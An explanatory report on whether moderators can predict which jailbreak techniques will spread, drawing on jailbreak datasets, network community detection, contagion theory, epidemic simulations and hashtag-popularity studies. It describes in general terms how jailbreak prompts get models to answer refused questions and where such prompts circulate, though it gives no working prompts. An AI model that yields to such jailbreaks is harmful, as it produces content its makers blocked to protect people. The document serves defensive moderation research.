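# Can moderators tell from early spread across online communities which jailbreak techniques will become widespread?

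## Jailbreaks, online communities and what a moderator would need to know

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. People post jailbreaks online and copy them from one another. A technique is a family of jailbreaks that share one approach. Suppose two new techniques appear in the same week and each has 50 posts so far. One has all its posts in a single forum, while the other has about eight in each of six forums. A moderator would need to know which technique is more likely to become widespread.

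*Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks* (Weng, Menczer and Ahn, 2013) found that Twitter hashtags were more likely to become popular if their first 50 tweets came from many separate groups of users. This is a reason to expect wider spread from jailbreak techniques that appear early in several separate forums, though nobody seems to have tested the idea directly on jailbreaks. Whether it applies to them depends partly on how people adopt jailbreaks and partly on what a given moderator can see.

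### What people copy, and where

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, describe how a model refuses a dangerous question when someone asks it plainly but answers when the question comes with a jailbreak. A jailbreak is ordinary text, averaging 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) in their collection, so anyone who can copy and paste can use it without understanding why it works. People can also change some of the wording before passing it on, so a technique may circulate in dozens of versions, and software that looks for exact copies would miss many of them.

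Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a model in the company's Claude series, distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones that work only in specific circumstances. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with several other companies. Quartz (2026) reported that its four axes are capability gain, the breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Only discoverability is closely related to spread, and a jailbreak that is easy to find may still not be widely used.

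Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collection websites. Reddit's forums are public, while people join Discord's chat servers through invitation links. On prompt-collection websites such as FlowGPT, users share and tag prompts of all kinds, and one site, JailbreakChat, let visitors vote on how well each jailbreak worked. *PrompTrend* (2025), a later project to collect jailbreaks, also drew on GitHub, where programmers keep code. It traced 42.9% of first sightings to Discord, which suggests that a moderator who reads only public pages will discover many techniques late.

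People on hacking forums may trade access to uncensored AI rather than jailbreaks. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a subscription service that will generate malware. Its customers don't need jailbreaks, so a count of jailbreak posts wouldn't include them.

### Communities and bridges

A community here means a group of people or sites densely linked to one another and sparsely linked to the rest, which may not correspond to a single forum. If the same two hundred people read and post in all six forums of the opening example, those forums amount to one community, and the technique has spread less widely than it seems. A very large forum may contain several communities that rarely interact. A bridge is a person, account or link that connects two communities, such as a user who belongs to both a Reddit forum and a private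 Discord server and carries prompts between them.

To find communities, it is not enough to look for groups with few links between them. As Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out, putting everybody into one group leaves no links between groups at all, and tells us nothing. The useful question is whether there are fewer links between groups than chance would produce. Modularity is a score for this: it measures how much denser links are inside communities than chance would make them. Written community by community, as in *Fuzzy Overlapping Community Quality Metrics* (2015), it is

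$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

where *m* is the number of links in the whole network, *L_c* is the number of links with both ends in community *c*, and *d_c* is the number of link ends in *c* (so a link inside the community counts twice). The first fraction is the share of all links that really do lie inside the community. The squared fraction is the share to expect by chance. Imagine cutting every link in half and rejoining the halves at random, so that each person keeps the same number of links. A random half belongs to someone in *c* with probability *d_c*/2*m*, and both halves of a link do so with roughly the square of that. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives the same baseline, which goes back to work by Newman and Girvan in 2004.

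In a network of six people, A to F, suppose that A, B and C all know one another, as do D, E and F, and that the only other link is between C and D. The network has seven links and so fourteen link ends. The group of A, B and C has three internal links and seven link ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179. The other group contributes the same, so *Q* is about 0.357. If C is moved into the group with D, E and F, the two contributions fall to about 0.061 each and *Q* drops to 0.122. If everybody is in one group, *Q* is exactly zero. The first of these three divisions has the highest *Q*, and it is also the one a person would pick by eye, with C and D as the bridge.

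Software does this from the list of links, without reading any posts. Programs take short cuts to find a division with a high score, because there are usually too many divisions to try them all. Six people can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and twenty people in about 52 trillion. One common method, which *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) describes, begins by moving each person into whichever neighbour's community raises the score most. Newman's own method splits the network in two, then tries to split each part again, and stops when no further split raises the score. Newman tried it on the friendships in a karate club at an American university, which had broken in two after a quarrel in the 1970s, and the program found the real division exactly. An earlier calculation by Wayne Zachary, who had observed the club, got one of 34 members wrong. *Case studies in network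 community detection* (Shai, Stanley and colleagues, 2017) explains that this member had more ties to the president's side but stayed with the instructor because of being three weeks from a black belt, which the links do not record.

The score has known faults. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) notes that values of about 0.3 to 0.4 tend to go with clear communities, but that a high value means little unless it is well above what a random network of the same size would give. *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* adds that in a large network the method can merge small communities into bigger ones. The second fault is probably more serious for jailbreaks, because the communities that share them vary so much in size. One of the Discord servers that Shen and colleagues studied had ten accounts sharing prompts, while the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit had 2.3 million users.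 If the method merged two small servers, a technique that spread from one to the other would appear to have stayed in the same community.

All this matters for measuring cross-community dispersion, which is how many communities an item has reached, and how evenly, at a given early moment. Researchers often measure the evenness with entropy. The accuracy of any dispersion measure depends on how accurately the communities have been mapped.

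### Simple and complex contagion

Whether early dispersion predicts later spread depends on how many exposures people need before they adopt something. In a simple contagion, such as many infections, one exposure can be enough, while in a complex contagion people usually need exposures from several different people. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017) illustrates the difference with HIV, which spreads readily through networks of casual ties, while measures to prevent it have largely failed to spread through the same networks.

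Suppose A and B, two of the six people above, take up a new technique. If one exposure is enough, C picks it up from them, D from C, and E and F from D. If everyone needs to hear from two adopters, C still takes it up, but D knows only one adopter, so the technique spreads no further. Adding links from B to D and from C to E would widen the bridge enough for the technique to reach everyone, because D would hear from B and C, E from C and D, and F from D and E.

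The two kinds of contagion therefore lead to opposite predictions about clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to know one another. For a simple contagion, clustered links are mostly redundant. Once A has told B and C, the link between B and C carries no new information, and a link to a stranger would spread the contagion further. For a complex contagion, that same link provides a second source of exposure, and a network with too little clustering may lack the wide bridges that the contagion needs to spread.

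More recent work suggests that this contrast is too simple. Older models often assumed that nobody adopts below the threshold and everybody adopts above it. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, instead gave each exposure below the threshold a lower probability of adoption and each exposure at or above it a higher one. In their simulations, even under the conditions that favoured clustering most, clustered networks outperformed random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the combinations they tried. Random links reach more new people, and this usually mattered at least as much as the reinforcement that clustered links provide. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) had already found that links between distant parts of a network speed up complex contagions too, provided that people sometimes adopt below the threshold.

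A reasonable guess is that jailbreaks spread mostly by simple contagion, though this may not hold for every technique. Guilbeault and colleagues expect complex contagion when a behaviour is costly, difficult or unfamiliar. Trying a jailbreak takes a minute, and the model's reply shows at once whether it worked, which suggests simple contagion. But forums are full of prompts that no longer work, so some users may wait until several people have vouched for one. Some may also worry about losing their accounts.

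Suppose one jailbreak technique has 50 posts in a single forum and another has eight posts in each of six forums. If one exposure is enough for people to adopt a technique, the one in six forums is the greater worry because it can reach six separate groups of new people. If jailbreaks are complex contagions, meaning that people need repeated exposure before adopting them, eight posts per forum may persuade nobody, while the technique with 50 posts could win over its forum without ever spreading further. Even before moderators know which view is right, a technique's appearance in six separate communities is some evidence that people need little persuading to adopt it, unless one enthusiast posted it in all six.

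### Three kinds of moderator

"Moderator" here means anyone who can act on spread. That covers people in very different positions.

A forum's volunteer moderators know the regulars, read the complaints, and can delete a post within minutes or expel its author, but they have no special view of other forums. In the opening example, a volunteer would see 50 posts about one technique or eight about the other, and couldn't tell from the posts alone that the technique with eight was also appearing on other forums.

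A platform's safety staff can look across all the forums on their own site, including accounts that are active in several, and can act on a whole forum at once. For instance, *Reddit Tamps Down on Hate Speech, Misinformation in 2 Forums* (Chow, 2022) reported that in March 2022 Reddit banned one forum with over 90,000 members and quarantined another. But staff may not notice a problem themselves. In late 2025, Reddit removed a faked bikini picture of a woman and the request for it after journalists at WIRED had pointed them out, according to The Star (2025). Reddit's staff also can't see into Discord or change the model that a jailbreak targets.

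A model maker's safeguards team can change the model's defences and see the prompts that reach it, whatever their source. Anthropic, for example, keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and runs safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. But a safeguards team has only an ordinary visitor's access to forums, cannot take down posts, and does not see what people try on competitors' models.

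### Four requirements

To predict which jailbreak techniques will spread widely, a moderator needs to identify the technique, see several communities, get a warning before its use peaks, and raise few false alarms. The closest evidence comes from simulated epidemics, hashtags, blogs, shared photos, jailbreak forums, a prompt-attack game and waves of AI image abuse, and the same four requirements apply to each.

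A hashtag is easy to identify because it is the same string of letters wherever it appears, but the same jailbreak technique can appear in differently worded prompts. Someone must decide which prompts belong together while there are only a few dozen of them. If the grouping is too fine, a technique that has reached six communities looks like six unrelated local ones.

Observing several communities depends on access as much as on method. Volunteer moderators, almost by definition, can't do it. Platform staff can do it within their own site, and a model maker can do it only if it collects posts from outside or can work out from its own traffic where a prompt came from.

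The warning must also come before the peak, when use or mention of the technique is highest. The time between the warning and the peak is the lead time, and how much of it a moderator needs depends on the remedy. Deleting a post takes almost no time, but changing a model's defences takes longer. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 over a single reported jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the date the model came back. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that it returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Those nineteen days included a dispute with the government, so they are a poor guide to how long a fix normally takes, but an hour's warning would still have been of little use.

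False alarms matter because they block harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's safeguards would sometimes do this, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

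This problem is harder for warnings about spread, because the base rate (the share of techniques that spread widely) is likely to be low. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 1,000 techniques become widespread, and a method flags 8 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 50 of the other 990. Its recall (the share of widespread techniques it catches) is 80%. But its precision (the share of warnings that prove right) is 8 in 58, or about 14%, so a moderator who acted on every warning would be wrong about six times in seven.

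## Simulated epidemics in networks divided into communities

A jailbreak technique that has reached six forums has crossed from one forum to another at least five times, unless the same person posted it in all of them. Epidemiologists have studied similar crossings for decades, because a disease is a much bigger problem once it spreads beyond one village. Much of their work uses simulations, in which a program builds a network of imaginary people, infects one of them and follows the infection from link to link. Researchers can then change the communities and keep everything else the same, which they can't do in a real outbreak.

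### How communities slow an infection

Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, simulated epidemics in a network of 2,000 people divided into 50 communities of 40. Each person had eight links inside their own community. Another 2,000 links ran between communities, so a person had ten links on average, two of them to other communities. An infected person had about a 6% chance each day of passing the infection along each link, and recovered and became immune after about five days. These settings give a basic reproduction number (R0) of about 3, meaning each early case causes about three more.

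At first the infection spreads quickly. One case leads to three and three lead to nine, as long as most of the people they meet are still susceptible. But in a community of 40, most of an infected person's contacts have already been infected after a few rounds, often by one another. New cases then fall, even though the infection is as contagious as ever. Most of the remaining susceptible people are in other communities and can be reached only through links between communities. The outbreak ends unless the infection crosses one of those links before the last infected person recovers. If it does cross, fast growth can begin again in another community.

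### The reproduction number of a community

It therefore helps to count communities as well as people. Let R* be the expected number of new communities that one infected community seeds. Vazquez, in *Epidemic outbreaks on structured populations*, calculates a number of this kind by multiplying the size of an outbreak inside a community by the share of people who are bridges. A slightly more general version is

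$$R^* = N \times s$$

where *N* is the number of people an outbreak infects inside one community, and *s* is the average number of successful outside seedings per infected person. A seeding is successful only if it starts an outbreak in the new community.

Suppose that an outbreak infects 200 people in each community it reaches. If *s* is 0.002, R* is 0.4. The first community leads to 0.4 others on average, those lead to another 0.16, and so on, so the outbreak reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, communities before it dies out. If *s* is 0.01, R* is 2. One community then leads to two others on average, those lead to four, and the infection can become global. But if crossings are independent, the first community leads to no others about 14% of the time, and the whole chain dies out by chance about 20% of the time.

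The first community has 200 infected people in both cases, so counting them doesn't help to tell an R* of 0.4 from an R* of 2. Fast growth isn't much help either. In a group where everyone mixes evenly, an infection with an R0 of 3 eventually reaches about 94% of people. One with an R0 of 12 spreads sooner but can add only the remaining 6%, so hardly any more people might carry it to other communities.

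### What the first few crossings reveal

The number of communities reached is more informative. Suppose a moderator knows that R* is either 0.4 or 2, and waits until the outbreak in the first community is over. If crossings are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

| New communities seeded | Probability if R* is 0.4 | Probability if R* is 2 | Which value the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
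| 0 | 67% | 14% | 0.4, by about 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | Neither |
| 2 | 5% | 27% | 2, by about 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 18% | 2, by about 25 to 1 |

A moderator who wants a warning before the peak can't wait that long. If each post counts as a case, the technique that has all 50 of its posts in a single forum has had 50 cases without a crossing. The chance of that is 61% if *s* is 0.01 and 90% if *s* is 0.002, so the lack of a crossing is only weak evidence that the technique will stay in that forum.

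The technique with eight posts in each of six forums has made five crossings in 48 posts, or about one per ten posts. If that rate continued and 200 people in each forum adopted the technique, R* would be about 20. Even if luck had tripled the number of crossings, R* would be about 7. So early crossings can be strong evidence that a technique will spread, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it won't.

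This works only if the five crossings were separate events and not the work of one enthusiast. A popular video could also bring a technique to all six forums in the same week without anyone carrying it between them. The first communities to adopt a technique may be unusually well connected, in which case later ones will pass it to fewer others and the early estimate of R* will be too high.

### When communities contain an outbreak

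To see how much communities matter, Salathé and Jones replaced links between communities with links inside them, one at a time. This raised modularity from 0.76 to above 0.9 while keeping the total number of links the same and barely changing the variation in how many each person had. They ran up to 2,000 epidemics on each network and averaged the results of those that infected at least 2% of the population.

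Epidemics were explosive at a modularity of 0.76. At about 0.9, more outbreaks died out locally, and those that escaped often passed through the communities almost one after another, with few new cases each day. Large epidemics could last a long time, and their final sizes varied more, which makes it harder to forecast an outbreak from its first cases.

Salathé and Jones also compared ways of choosing whom to vaccinate when there is only enough vaccine for a few people. In strongly divided networks, choosing people who bridge communities, who may have few links, worked better than the common strategy of choosing those with the most links. The best method overall scored people by how often a random walk between two others would pass through them. It also did best on networks drawn from Facebook friendships at five American universities, where the researchers assumed that friends met regularly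 if they lived in the same dormitory or studied the same subject in the same year.

That method needs a complete map of the network, which health officials rarely have, so Salathé and Jones designed a search that needs no map. It moves from contact to contact until it reaches someone who is linked to none of the people already visited except the one just before. That previous person is probably a bridge. The search then checks whether two other contacts of the person it has just reached are linked to anyone visited earlier. If neither is, it selects the suspected bridge for vaccination. This usually prevented more cases than vaccinating random contacts of random people, the only other method Salathé and Jones knew of that needs no map. It did slightly worse when modularity was extremely high, because outbreaks then rarely left their first community and vaccinating bridges was pointless.

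Modularity may matter less than these results suggest. Sah and colleagues (2017), in *Unraveling the disease consequences and mechanisms of modular structure*, studied animal social networks and found that communities noticeably reduced disease burden only when modularity was very high. Infections then became trapped in a few subgroups or took much longer to leave them. For less divided networks, they concluded that a simpler model that includes only group sizes and the variation in individual contacts may be enough for rough estimates.

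One explanation is based on R*. In Salathé and Jones's starting network, each person has an average of two links to other communities, and an infected person has a probability of about 0.23 of passing the infection along any given link before recovering. If an outbreak infected half of a community of 40, those 20 people would pass the infection to other communities about nine times. With half as many outside links, they would still do so four or five times, and most communities would probably catch it eventually. The number would fall to 1 only when about 2% of links ran between communities, a modularity of roughly 0.96. So communities can be obvious on a map of the network but do little to contain an infection.

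Some real networks do seem divided enough to limit spread. *Social structure contains epidemics and regulates individual roles in disease transmission* reports that, in simulations on badger contact networks, spatial structure made large epidemics less likely. Jailbreak forums are probably less separate than groups of badgers, since one person can read several forums and copy prompts between them.

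### Outbreaks that fade and return

*Multiscale, resurgent epidemics in a hierarchical metapopulation model* (Watts, Muhamad and colleagues, 2005) simulated epidemics among people who travel. In its main example, 102,400 people lived in groups of 100, which belonged to larger groups, as neighbourhoods belong to cities and cities to regions. At each step, everyone met one other member of their current group. People occasionally moved to another group, more often a near one than a distant one.

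The researchers calculated how many infected people would leave a group, on average, before recovering. Outbreaks stayed local when this number was below about 1 but could reach any scale when it was higher. Vazquez later confirmed the threshold mathematically. The number is closely related to R* but somewhat higher because it includes travellers who infect nobody when they arrive.

Once outbreaks could escape the group where they began, their final size depended heavily on luck. With every setting held constant, many stayed tiny and the rest were spread fairly evenly across all sizes. Raising R0 from 3 to 12 made little difference. Watts and colleagues attribute the variation to rare events in which a few infected travellers introduced the disease to groups that had not yet had it. They note that SARS in 2003 and the influenza of 1918 both had an estimated R0 of about 3, yet SARS infected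 thousands of people and the influenza tens of millions. Control measures no doubt explain part of that gap, but the simulations produced equally large differences by chance alone.

This limits what any early warning can do. Even if a moderator knew R* exactly, a technique with good prospects would sometimes fail, and one with modest prospects would sometimes cross into another community by chance and spread widely.

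Many of the simulated epidemics also had more than one peak. Cases fell as the infection ran out of susceptible people in one part of the population, then rose again when a traveller took it to another. The worldwide SARS figures for 2003 show similar falls and surges. In *Epidemic Wave Dynamics Attributable to Urban Community Structure*, Hoen, Hladish and colleagues (2015) found several waves when they simulated epidemics on a contact network based on a city's Wi-Fi records. Vazquez attributes the waves to the time an infection takes to reach a bridge. If people inside a community are many steps apart, the local outbreak is well advanced before the infection reaches the next community, so the two outbreaks are partly separate in time.

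Vazquez suggests that communities may also explain why AIDS cases in the United States and Britain fell and then rose again. To check that the epidemic was above the threshold, he multiplied the number of people living with AIDS in each American state by the share of its residents who had moved away. The result was above 1 for most states and above 1,000 for California and New York. These figures are hard to take literally because the calculation counts every infected person who moves as the start of a new outbreak.

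Repeated waves make it harder to tell when a jailbreak technique has peaked. If posts about it are declining in the forum where it began, the technique may have stopped working, or it may only have run out of new users there. A moderator who looked only at that forum could stop tracking the technique just before it spread widely in another.

### When one exposure isn't enough

The epidemics described so far are all simple contagions. In a complex contagion, a single crossing into a new community usually does not lead to further spread there, so early crossings are less useful for predicting later spread.

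In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) consider people arranged in a circle, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. If everyone adopts a behaviour after hearing about it from two adopters, it can spread steadily around the circle, because the next person along always has links to two adopters. A single link across the circle isn't enough to spread the behaviour to the far side. That takes three links. Two connect one person on the far side to two adopters, and the third connects a neighbour to an adopter, so that the neighbour hears from both that adopter and the first convert. If people need to hear from three adopters, it takes six links.

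Centola and Macy then simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced some of the local links with random ones. The random links sped up simple contagions, and no number of them did any harm. When people adopted only after two of their contacts had, a moderate number of random links helped, but the contagion failed once more than about 10% of links were random. When people needed three contacts, the limit was about 3%. Every run on the grid reached either at least 99% of people or fewer than 1%.

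Centola and Macy got similar results when adoption was probabilistic rather than set by a strict threshold, which seems at odds with *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*. The disagreement may be partly because people in Centola and Macy's version could also give up the behaviour, so they needed their neighbours' support to continue. Someone who has copied a jailbreak doesn't need that support to use it again.

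A complex contagion also doesn't have to stay in one place. Guilbeault and colleagues note that wide bridges can form on social media sites such as Facebook, even between people who live far apart. Two forums that share hundreds of members would have a wide bridge between them, although they might then count as one community.

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the idea on 1,528 real people who joined an online health community. Centola randomly assigned them to a clustered network or a random one. In both networks, each person had six or eight "health buddies". Whenever someone registered for a health forum, the system emailed that person's buddies to invite them to register too. Nobody could have heard of the forum in any other way.

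Across six pairs of networks, an average of 54% of people registered in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones. Registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after the first, and a third invitation raised the likelihood again, though by less.

This is good evidence that reinforcement can matter, because only the arrangement of links differed between the two conditions. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the benefit of registering for an unknown forum is harder to judge than the benefit of a jailbreak. The networks also had at most 144 people each, so long links shortened paths less than they would in a larger network. The behaviour still reached more than a third of people in the random networks, where a person's buddies had no links to one another.

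A complex contagion may spread best when community structure is moderately strong. In *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*, Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) simulated 131,056 people with an average of 20 links each, in two equal communities, A and B. People adopted once about 40% of their contacts had done so. All the initial adopters were in A, and the researchers varied the share of links between the two communities.

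In one set of runs, the initial adopters made up 17% of the population, or 34% of community A. When very few links crossed between the communities, everyone in A adopted but the contagion never took hold in B. When too many crossed, people in A had so many contacts in B, where nobody had adopted yet, that the contagion stalled in A. Between these extremes, it spread throughout A and then B. The contagion needed the fewest initial adopters when about 22% of links crossed. This corresponds to a modularity of about 0.28, and the maximum for two equal communities is 0.5. At that level, people in B have four or five contacts in A on average, which is too few to persuade most of them. But some have eight or more by chance, and once they adopt, they help persuade the rest.

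The equations in this model imply that a contagion could reach everyone if its initial adopters were concentrated in A, but would not spread if the same number were divided evenly between A and B. With an even division, about 17% of each person's contacts would have adopted at the start, however many links crossed between the communities, and that is too few for the contagion to spread. For a contagion of this kind, a moderator who watched only widely dispersed items would miss the concentrated ones that could become widespread.

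However, the simulation starts with a third of a community already convinced, which is a much later stage of spread than a technique's first 50 posts. The adoption threshold is also a share of each person's contacts, so contacts who haven't adopted make it harder to reach. This assumption may fit a fashion or a political movement better than a prompt that anyone can try alone.

Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion*, also found an optimal modularity for speed, but it depended on the number of initial adopters and how far the contagion had to spread.

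### Telling the two kinds apart

Simulations can't show whether jailbreaks spread by simple or complex contagion. That takes data on how people respond to each new exposure, and such data are easy to misread. Centola and Macy distinguish between needing several exposures and needing several sources. Suppose every exposure has an independent 10% chance of persuading someone. After one exposure 10% of people will have adopted, after two 19%, and after three about 27%. The total rises even though nobody needs reinforcement. A better test is to measure how often people who did not adopt after hearing from one person adopt after hearing from a second. If the rate is still about 10%, the contagion looks simple, but if it jumps to 30%, the second source is reinforcing the first.

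Centola could run this kind of test because the experiment recorded every invitation. Forum data are harder to interpret. People who ignore the first exposure may be less interested in the technique, which lowers the apparent effect of a second exposure. People with several adopting friends may share those friends' interests, which raises the apparent effect. Someone who collects public posts can see who wrote about a technique but not who read about it, so a person's apparent first exposure may be their fifth. A platform's safety staff may have records of what people viewed, so they are better placed to run the test than a volunteer or a model maker.

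The pattern of spread between communities is a rougher test of whether jailbreaks are simple or complex contagions. In simulations on animal networks, *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* (2026) found that fragmenting a network slowed disease but sped up complex behavioural contagions. If jailbreaks are simple contagions, a single post by a newcomer should often be enough to start a technique spreading in a forum with few ties to the others. If they are complex, such posts should usually fail, and techniques should spread mainly between forums that share many members.

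The closest evidence from real online behaviour somewhat favours simple contagion. Popular Twitter hashtags spread much as infections do. Players of a prompt-attack game copied attacks that worked, and one convincing example may be enough for a player to copy an attack.

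## Twitter hashtags in 2012: predicting popularity from the first 50 tweets

A hashtag is a keyword that labels a tweet's topic, and anyone can copy one by typing it. Weng and colleagues tested whether they could predict how popular a new hashtag would become from the first 50 tweets containing it. Their study is the best-known evidence that early spread across communities predicts later popularity.

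### Tweets, users and communities

The researchers collected a 10% sample of all public tweets from 24 March to 25 April 2012 and kept those in English. This left about 122 million tweets by 14.6 million users, with 10.4 million different hashtags. They counted a hashtag as new if it had appeared in fewer than 20 tweets during the previous month. If that count also came from a 10% sample, 20 tweets would correspond to about 200 on all of Twitter, so some "new" hashtags may already have had a small following. A hashtag for a yearly event could also count as new every year.

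To map the communities, Weng and colleagues chose 595,460 users at random and linked two of them only if each followed the other, because mutual links reflect more stable social ties. They then ran Infomap, a program that looks for groups in which a random walk along the links tends to stay for a long time. Link clustering, a very different method, gave similar results, and so did networks built from retweets (forwarded tweets) and mentions.

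Infomap identified communities using only the list of who followed whom, so the researchers could check them against separate data on how often people communicated. Those data supported the communities, because links inside them carried more messages than links between them, and people directed more of their activity to members of their own community.

### Dominance and entropy

Weng and colleagues measured how concentrated each hashtag was in two ways. Dominance is the share of its tweets that come from the community using it most. Entropy takes account of all the communities:

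$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where *p_c* is the share of the hashtag's tweets that come from community *c*. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. High dominance or low entropy means that the hashtag is concentrated in few communities.

A hashtag with 45 tweets in one community and 5 in another has a dominance of 0.9. Its entropy is 0.47 bits, with 0.9 × 0.152 from the first community and 0.1 × 3.322 from the second. A hashtag with ten tweets in each of five communities has a dominance of 0.2 and an entropy of 2.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of communities over which an evenly spread hashtag would be equally dispersed, which is about 1.4 for the first hashtag and five for the second.

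Unlike a count of communities, entropy reflects how evenly tweets are spread among them. A hashtag with 46 tweets in one community and one in each of four others has also reached five communities, but its entropy is only 0.56 bits. Of the two jailbreak techniques in the opening example, the one with 50 posts in a single forum has an entropy of zero, and the one with eight posts in each of six forums has an entropy of 2.58 bits.

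The researchers calculated both measures twice, first counting tweets and then counting the people who wrote them. If one person has used a hashtag 40 times, counting tweets makes it look far more popular in that person's community than it is.

Communities also differ in size. If one community posted 40% of all tweets, it would post about 40% of the tweets with a hashtag that interested everyone equally. Weng and colleagues therefore divided each hashtag's dominance and entropy by the values expected if random users had posted its tweets.

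### Why popular hashtags looked like infections

That random benchmark was the simplest of four models with which the researchers compared the real hashtags.

- **Random sampling** picks tweets or users at random and ignores the network.
- **The simple cascade** begins with a random user. At each step there is an 85% chance that a random adopter passes the hashtag to one of their contacts, and a 15% chance that it starts again with a new random user.
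- **Social reinforcement** works in a similar way, except that the next adopter is always the person with the most contacts who have already adopted.
- **Homophily**, the tendency of similar people to form ties, is represented by a simple cascade in which only contacts in the same community can adopt.

The researchers ran each simulation 100 times, and each run produced ten times as many tweets as they had for the hashtag. They then drew ten random samples from each run, each containing a tenth of the tweets, to imitate how the real data was sampled.

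The simple cascade concentrates a hashtag somewhat within communities, because most of a person's contacts belong to their own community. Social reinforcement concentrates it more, because once several people in a close-knit group have adopted the hashtag, the person with the most adopting contacts is usually in that group too and adopts next.

Most hashtags never became popular, and their first 50 tweets were at least as concentrated as in the reinforcement or homophily model. The first 50 tweets of popular hashtags were about as dispersed as in the simple cascade. Weng and colleagues also counted how many times people had seen a hashtag before first using it. This number was about the same as in the simple cascade for popular hashtags, and as high as in the reinforcement or homophily model for the others.

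This resembles the difference between simple and complex contagion, but it doesn't establish that unpopular hashtags needed reinforcement. The researchers deliberately used "complex contagion" broadly, to include homophily. A hashtag about a local football club may stay in one community because nobody else cares about the club, even if every fan would use it after one exposure. The count of exposures doesn't show whether reinforcement was needed either, because it leaves out people who saw a hashtag several times and ignored it.

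### The predictor

Weng and colleagues then tried to predict which hashtags would become popular. They gave a computer program six facts about the first 50 tweets of each one. Two concerned its early popularity: the number of people who had used it, and the number of their contacts who had not. The other four concerned communities:

- the number of communities it had reached
- the entropy of its tweets
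- the entropy of its adopters
- the share of interactions about it that took place within a community.

The program was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hashtag has reached more than six communities and, if so, whether its entropy is above 2 bits. The program derives these questions from past examples. It built 500 trees, each with four randomly chosen features. The researchers divided the hashtags into ten parts, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part.

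They compared the result with random choice and with the same program minus the four community features. The table lists precision first, then recall.

| Hashtags counted as popular | Random choice | Without community features | With community features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by adopters | 27%, 27% | 52%, 50% | 72%, 68% |
| Top 20% by adopters | 17%, 17% | 45%, 40% | 64%, 60% |
| Top 10% by adopters | 9%, 9% | 17%, 13% | 62%, 42% |
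| Top 10% by tweets | 11%, 11% | 17%, 11% | 66%, 36% |

In identifying the top 10% of hashtags by number of adopters, the full predictor had about seven times the precision and more than four times the recall of random choice. Its precision and recall were both more than three times those of the version without community features.

If 90 of 1,000 hashtags become popular, the full predictor would give a moderator about 61 warnings, of which 38 would be right. It would miss the other 52 popular hashtags, which is more than half. Without the community features, it would give about 69 warnings, and only 12 would be right.

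Community features help more when popularity is defined more strictly. For the top 30% of hashtags, they still raise precision from 52% to 72%. As the definition gets stricter, precision falls only a little with community features but sharply without them, which is encouraging for anyone interested in the few items that spread most. But the version without these features was a weak baseline, because every hashtag had 50 tweets when the program made its prediction. That version could use only the number of people who had written the tweets and how many contacts those people had.

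The full predictor wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the unpopular hashtags. If its error rates stayed the same and 1% of hashtags became popular, only about 14% of its warnings would be right.

### Does speed predict better?

The 2013 predictor had no information about timing. It did not distinguish fifty tweets in ten minutes from fifty tweets in ten days, although one would expect the faster hashtag to become more popular. If faster hashtags also tend to be more dispersed across communities, the community features may have predicted popularity partly because they reflected speed.

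*Predicting Successful Memes Using Network and Community Structure* (Weng, Menczer and Ahn, 2014) compared three groups of early predictors of a hashtag's popularity: the influence of early adopters, concentration in communities and the timing of adoptions. Community features were the strongest predictors. This agrees with *Toward Emerging Topic Detection for Business Intelligence* (2010), which found that dispersion was the best early predictor for memes on blogs. Contrary to common belief, early popularity was a poor guide to later popularity. The method was especially good at detecting very popular and very unpopular hashtags. According to Shubeck and Huette, in *Predicting Meme Success with Linguistic Features in a Multilayer Backpropagation Network*, it could predict popularity up to two months ahead.

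Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2019) got a different result from the same Twitter data in *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, which followed retweets instead of hashtags. For each of 1,272 tweets, they used the first 50 retweets to estimate its infectivity, the probability that a follower would retweet it within a day. Adding this estimate to the two basic features from 2013 produced a better predictor than adding community features in most cases, and a predictor with both did best.

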